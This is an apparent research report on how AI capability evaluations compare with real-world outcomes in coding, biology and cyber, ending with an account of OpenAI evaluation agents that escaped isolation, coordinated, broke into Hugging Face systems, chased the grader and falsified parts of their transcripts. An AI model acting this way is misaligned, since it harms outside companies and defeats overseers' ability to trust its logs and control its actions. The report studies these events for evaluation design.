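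Logs can also distinguish between failures that receive the same score. An agent that fails because of a typing error is much less worrying than one that fails after deleting part of a project. But logs are less useful for detecting memorised answers, unless the model's output refers to what it memorised, as GPT-5.2's did with the Django parameter. Logs also can't establish whether a project's maintainers would want the code.

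### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%.

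After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the tests with the maintainers' decisions cut the estimated time horizon from about 50 minutes to about eight, though both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

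This is a within-type effect, because the problems were the same and only the judge changed. Its size is less certain for the benchmark as a whole, because the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, and METR had no reviewer from Django. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

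The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. All of these faults matter to a company that wants to use the code. A safety evaluator would weigh them differently, because an attacker needs a tool that works and has little reason to care about style. The maintainers' verdict is a good measure of usefulness, but it could understate a dangerous ability.

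### Timing developers with and without AI

Test scores and acceptance rates do not show how much time AI saves, because a developer can repair a poor answer or waste an afternoon on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that measured how AI tools affected the time developers took. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

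Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Both results can be true, because an AI model that scores 50% on a benchmark can either save developers time or slow them down. Suppose that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and that a developer spends 20 minutes instructing the model and checking its answer, then starts again by hand if the answer is unusable. If every answer that passes the benchmark's tests is usable, the task takes an average of 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, 17% less than by hand. If half of the passing answers are unusable, as in METR's review, only a quarter of all answers are usable, and the average rises to 20 + 0.75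 × 60 = 65 minutes, 8% more than by hand. These figures are invented, and real developers often repair an answer instead of discarding it, so the example doesn't explain the 19% slowdown.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and including 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI.

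Withholding tasks in this way can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts four of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other six, the total falls from 100 hours to 64, a saving of 36%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours by hand and 61 with AI, so the trial would find a saving of only 13%.

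Other changes made the timings harder to interpret. Developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless describes the new data as suggesting "material acceleration". That conclusion depends heavily on interviews and on the likely direction of the bias, since both intervals include zero effect.

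METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks that developers cannot choose, and trials in which each developer works either always with AI or always without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would make it harder to recruit developers who dislike working without AI.

### A company that set out to double its output

Studies based on records from ordinary work don't require people to give up their tools, but they lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

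The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave much smaller average effects, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with experience.

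The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

The study provides little evidence about whether higher benchmark scores lead to more output. Three new Claude models came out during the period, but the company was also using AI more each month, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two. When they tested for an imaginary release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

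They did find that starting to use AI raised output more in newer repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. SWE-bench Verified comes from long-established projects, so its problems may resemble the code where this company gained least. But newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

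The company's reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Merge rates and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work changed little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures could miss defects that appear later.

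These changes also affect how to read METR's comparison, which judged code by whether a maintainer decided to merge it. If companies merge more code without human review, more AI-written changes will meet that standard even if the code is no better. The shift may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

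### From code to released software

A merged change is several steps from a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked those steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

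| Stage of work | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. An elasticity below 1 means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), the output of a stage is:

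output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the AI-assisted input and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Increasing *A* without limit raises output by only 26%, unless people also do more or AI takes over some of their work.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can write a code change for a problem that someone has already described, but not whether it can decide what to build, get a change through review or prepare a release. A large and real improvement in scores could therefore have only a small effect on finished software.

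The effect on users seems even smaller. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them; the data fit either explanation. The figures also exclude software that companies build only for themselves, such as an AI developer's research code, which doesn't have to attract customers. The small rise in releases and the flat use of apps are therefore weak evidence that AI is having little effect on AI research.

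## Biology tests and a laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can check coding benchmarks against the code that programmers merge, but they can't check biological weapons tests against real use, which they hope to prevent. Evaluators have mostly relied on written questions about laboratory work. In 2026, a large trial added evidence from novices who attempted harmless versions of that work in a laboratory, some with AI models and some without.

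### The question sets most companies use

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed for Epoch AI what eight AI companies had published about their biological-risk tests. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public benchmarks appeared most often.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the oldest of the three, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions and its chemistry part has 408. It was meant to support research on "unlearning", which removes hazardous knowledge from a trained model. It therefore tests what a model knows, and Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz.

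LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, DNA sequences, cloning and scientific figures. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that FutureHouse planted in published protocols. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on such questions within about two months of the benchmark's release in July 2024. Experts with internet access scored about 79%. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

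The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built it from questions, often with images, about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, whose answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in early 2025, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models it covers, about the same as teams of top virologists.

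VCT scores are not always comparable. Hindustan Times counts 322 questions in the test, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 and uses only the 107 that need no images. That report also cautions that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

### When a high score stops being reassuring

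Ho and Berg found that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated by June 2025 and that VCT was not. But even an unsaturated test can't always rule out danger. Companies had treated scores below the experts' as a sign that a model could not help an amateur much. That argument no longer works once a model beats the experts, even if the model still gets 40% of the questions wrong. VCT is still useful for comparing how much virology two models know, but not for showing that either is safe.

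Ho and Berg call low scores a good sign but high scores "highly ambiguous", because the questions leave out so much of the work. Sceptics had objected that laboratory work takes manual skill, which people learn by doing, and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The companies' tests did not fully address either objection. Ho and Berg consider both reasonable but think the first may be overstated, since virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles.

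Companies' private tests added less evidence than readers might expect from their number, because outsiders could not interpret them. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that, or 125%, and the company did not say in the system card whether scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic still disclosed more than its competitors, reporting ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and Ho and Berg found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

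### Decisions made without a clear answer

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

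Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but they found no strong evidence in existing tests that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. These judgements are consistent if the developer has to show that a model is safe. If critics had to show that it was dangerous, the same evidence would have justified releasing Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards.

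In July 2025, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. It defined that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Precautionary filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones from scientists. METR argues that companies should build the filters early, so that they have time to reduce these errors before reaching a threshold that makes the filters essential.

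In 2026, Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for replacing the experts who develop new ones. A score above the expert average isn't enough to show that a model has reached CB-2, because an expert's work includes choosing a line of research and noticing when it has failed. Anthropic therefore also relied on the disqualifying weaknesses described earlier.

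### What evaluators use instead

One response to saturation was to write harder questions. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, replaces multiple choice with open answers and often requires the model to find or read documents. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. The lower scores leave room to measure improvement, but they also suggest how much the earlier format had helped the models. Another new benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because they could be used in weapons.

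Evaluators also began to set tasks instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The suite is more realistic than a quiz, but it can't support a rule-out argument that uses the median expert's score as its cutoff, because every agent already exceeds it. The robot results also weaken the objection about manual skill, at least for steps that a robot can do.

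OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because real laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks based on figures from scientific papers may miss. OpenAI says the benchmark is meant to help scientists, but interpreting a failed experiment is also what a novice working alone would most need help with.

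Unlike these suites, uplift studies test people using a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks done entirely on a computer. The participants didn't have to handle a pipette or keep cells alive, so the study doesn't address the sceptics' objection about manual skill.

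### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, another nonprofit in Cambridge, ran a randomised trial of manual laboratory work from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Everyone received a four-hour introduction to language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The second group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The companies'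 safety classifiers were off, which makes refusals a less likely explanation for the results.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones, but no protocols. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help or study at home.

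The first of the five tasks was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were to keep human cells growing, join pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. The last was to measure an amount of RNA. The core tasks correspond to the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team kept them separate and used unrelated, harmless materials, so nobody carried out the full procedure.

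The team's preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
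| Later estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the primary endpoint was not statistically significant and slightly favoured the internet group. The group with models did better on most of the smaller measures. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and finished cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

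The cell-culture result was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. That analysis is less reliable than one including everyone, because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups and the team did not correct for testing several outcomes.

Hong and colleagues produced the estimate of 1.42 after seeing the results. The harder tasks had too few successes to analyze separately in an informative way, so the team fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the results for cell culture inform the estimate for cloning. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task of this kind, and a low probability that the effect is larger than 2.62 times. The primary result has the same upper limit by coincidence, since it comes from a different calculation about a different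 outcome.

### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance has a large effect on the comparison. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18.

The team sized the trial on the expectation that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with models. At 40.4%, about 31 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded. Only four did, which is strong evidence against an effect that large, at least for these models and conditions.

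The trial was too small to exclude a more modest effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect an effect only about 36% of the time if models doubled the odds of success, and 73% of the time if models tripled them. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

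The success rate with the internet alone was low. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

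Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 people lowered their estimates, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The changes were small even though the result surprised most of the group. That makes sense if such an outbreak depends on much more than whether novices can follow a protocol. The forecast also covers accidental leaks from laboratories.

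### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The result seemed to support the sceptics who stress manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reach a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before assembling anything. Both choices can be made entirely on a computer.

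Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four more used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis suggested that most people had failed at the bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct.

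If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, a large share of the failures involved planning mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

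Manual skill probably still mattered. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and demonstrations may be better than text for teaching techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Model users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped.

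### Two readings of the result

On one reading, the benchmarks overstated the danger. Models that beat virologists at troubleshooting questions gave novices little or no measurable help in completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the questions. Novices may not be able to describe a problem precisely or notice a wrong answer, as experts can. Some of the gap also appears in written tests. Novices using models scored 28% on VCT, according to Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models score alone, though the novices may have used older models.

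On the other reading, the trial was too small and its models too old to be reassuring. Participants got access to GPT-5 only 15 days before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Stronger models followed, some specialised for biology. The participants also had only eight weeks and little practice using AI, whereas a determined attacker could spend much longer and use tools that others have built on the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

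Other features of the trial, however, may have made the success rates in both groups higher than they would be for a complete project. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning task and didn't require participants to combine the steps. An attacker starting with nothing would have none of these advantages.

Both readings can be right because they concern different claims. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that a model's score on expert-written questions is a poor guide to how much the model helps a novice. It is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe, because the advice that failed in the cloning task is what is most likely to have improved. The trial therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's later judgement that its models had reached CB-1. It has almost no bearing on CB-2, because none of the participants was an expert.

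### The prospects for a newer trial

No completed laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to be public. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the cloning mistakes. If a repeat found 25% success with models and 5% without, the forecasters would put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.7%.

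METR, in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use for each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for VCT and an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled staff are harder to find than the money, since four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. Trials with experts would be more relevant to CB-2 but even harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than students and success in developing something new is difficult to define in advance.

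The results of any such trial will arrive after the models it tested are in use. Four leading models came out while this trial was running. The co-author accepts the delay for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards when results arrive. A company can't do that once it has published a model for anyone to download.

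## Cyber tests, simulated networks and real systems

Cyber evaluators can copy their target more closely than biologists can, because a practice network can run the same software as a company's. Since 2023 they have moved from short puzzles to simulated company networks. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This gave evaluators an unplanned chance to compare their tests with reality.

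### From puzzle contests to company networks

Many early cyber tests came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players exploit a weakness in a practice system to obtain a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 puzzles from four contests and measured their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each one. These times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models tested solved a puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, so the benchmark gave a clear upper limit on what models could do in 2024. That limit is not comparable with METR's time horizons, because the fastest team in a contest is likely to be much quicker than a typical professional.

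Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that puzzle contests may be approaching saturation.

Puzzles leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. Each one usually tests a single skill, while an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many computers. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. These failures seem to suggest that such tests overestimate it, since a test that misses them would make a model look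 better at complete attacks than it is.

### Scoring "The Last Ones"

To test complete attacks, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. In the first, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network and must reach a protected internal database and copy its contents. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how many attempts reach the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same range more coarsely, grouping the steps into nine milestones. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

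In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18, only a little better than Opus 4.6's average.

AISI then tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap of at least three would appear about a quarter of the time even if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.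 Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and in April Mythos Preview had got stuck in its ordinary office-network sections.

Small gains in reliability have large effects over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% success on each to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and the model can retry them, but they suggest why a later version of one model could double its completion rate without any dramatic new skill. A developer who based a release decision on the April results would have been relying on an outdated estimate a month later.

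### How the range differs from a defended network

AISI states that its ranges have no active defenders, lack much of the defensive software that companies use, and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview also had explicit instructions to attack and started inside the network. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

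Defenders could change the results considerably. If each step carried a 5% chance that someone would notice and end the attack, a model that finished 60% of the time without defenders would finish about 12% of the time. The real effect could be smaller, because a model with a reason to avoid alerts might behave more quietly. The existing range gives the model no such reason, so it cannot measure that. In May, AISI was developing ranges with active defences, which RAND also recommends.

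AISI has a separate suite of shorter tasks, from which it calculates time horizons much as METR does. Only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. With it, AISI can compare models over time, and it found that the length of task models complete had doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above that trend. But because the limit restricts what models can do, results obtained under it cannot support a rule-out argument.

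In one case outside the ranges, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a misconfigured cloud system could reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI compares this to the skills its ranges test, and its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. This is some evidence that the ability to combine steps carries over beyond the ranges, though searching a system for weaknesses is easier than attacking one while its defenders respond.

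### ExploitGym and its several success rates

*ExploitGym* tests a narrower skill than the ranges, but with flaws from real software. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), a mainly academic team with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, assembled its 898 tasks from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets a known flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working attack that captures a flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

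| Model | Captured the flag | Also used the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's success rate is 25%, 17% or 5%, depending on the column. Wang and colleagues use the middle figure as their headline because it lets them compare models on the same flaws. The first is more relevant to someone worried about break-ins by any route, and the last to someone asking about ordinary computers. The 5% is a minimum, because the team switched the defences on only for tasks that the model had already solved without them. Each model also had only one attempt per task, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the team extended the time limit to six hours.

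Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because not every flaw can be turned into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If that is right, the highest score possible without cheating is 60% to 70%, and the 54.8% that Google later reported for Gemini 4 Carbon is much closer to the maximum than it appears.

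The actual maximum score depends on what the grader checks. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, not how the model had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 78% of the tasks, all but 198. That is above the maximum implied by METR's figure, so the models had probably captured some flags through flaws other than the assigned ones. Two companies' ExploitGym scores are therefore comparable only if both also checked how their models obtained the flags.

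### An evaluation that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never planned to release. It had turned off some of the safeguards its products have so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, off the internet and isolated from one another. From 8 July, some agents got around both restrictions.

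Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, stopped the runs and removed ExploitGym from its list of evaluations.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it provided free computing credits and could redact non-public information. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

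None of this improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the flags they were supposed to capture, without solving the tasks. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those flags, and OpenAI was not checking how the agents had obtained them. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper online and expected such a check, so they kept looking for a way past it.

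The score could therefore have been wrong in both directions. An agent that submitted its flag would have received credit for a task it had not solved, while one that failed an impossible task would have looked incapable even if it was helping to break into a real company. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. Failing those tasks was not evidence that a model lacked the dangerous ability.

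Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading agents' logs to catch such errors, and in this case the logs did show what had happened. But METR found that agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small trials that were easy to spot. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so evaluators need a record that the agent cannot alter.

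### What the agents were after

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to focus more on how the scorer worked than on stealing answers. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, in which case there would have been no solution to steal.

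METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When METR assigned each agent one main motive, it was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The two motives overlap, because an agent could study another agent's successful attempt either to copy the answer or to learn what the scorer accepted.

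These figures are uncertain. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze it. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and it found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

OpenAI's account of 26 August is closer to METR's than its first one was. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that reasoning about the grader led many agents to continue after they had the right flag. The disagreement affects test design, because keeping answers offline can remove the temptation to look them up but won't be enough if agents are trying to influence the scorer. In that case, removing impossible tasks or giving credit for reporting them may help more. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop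 safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

Cheating had already complicated METR's time-horizon results for GPT-5.6 Sol, but there the only question was how to count the runs. In July, the attempt to cheat demonstrated the ability that the test was meant to measure.

### Ability against real defences

OpenAI argues the incident shows that abilities seen in AISI's ranges "do apply in real-world settings". This is well supported as a claim about what is possible. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems, with no person directing the attack. Hugging Face also had a security team, which AISI's ranges lack. The team detected the intrusion and stopped it, but the agents had access for about two days.

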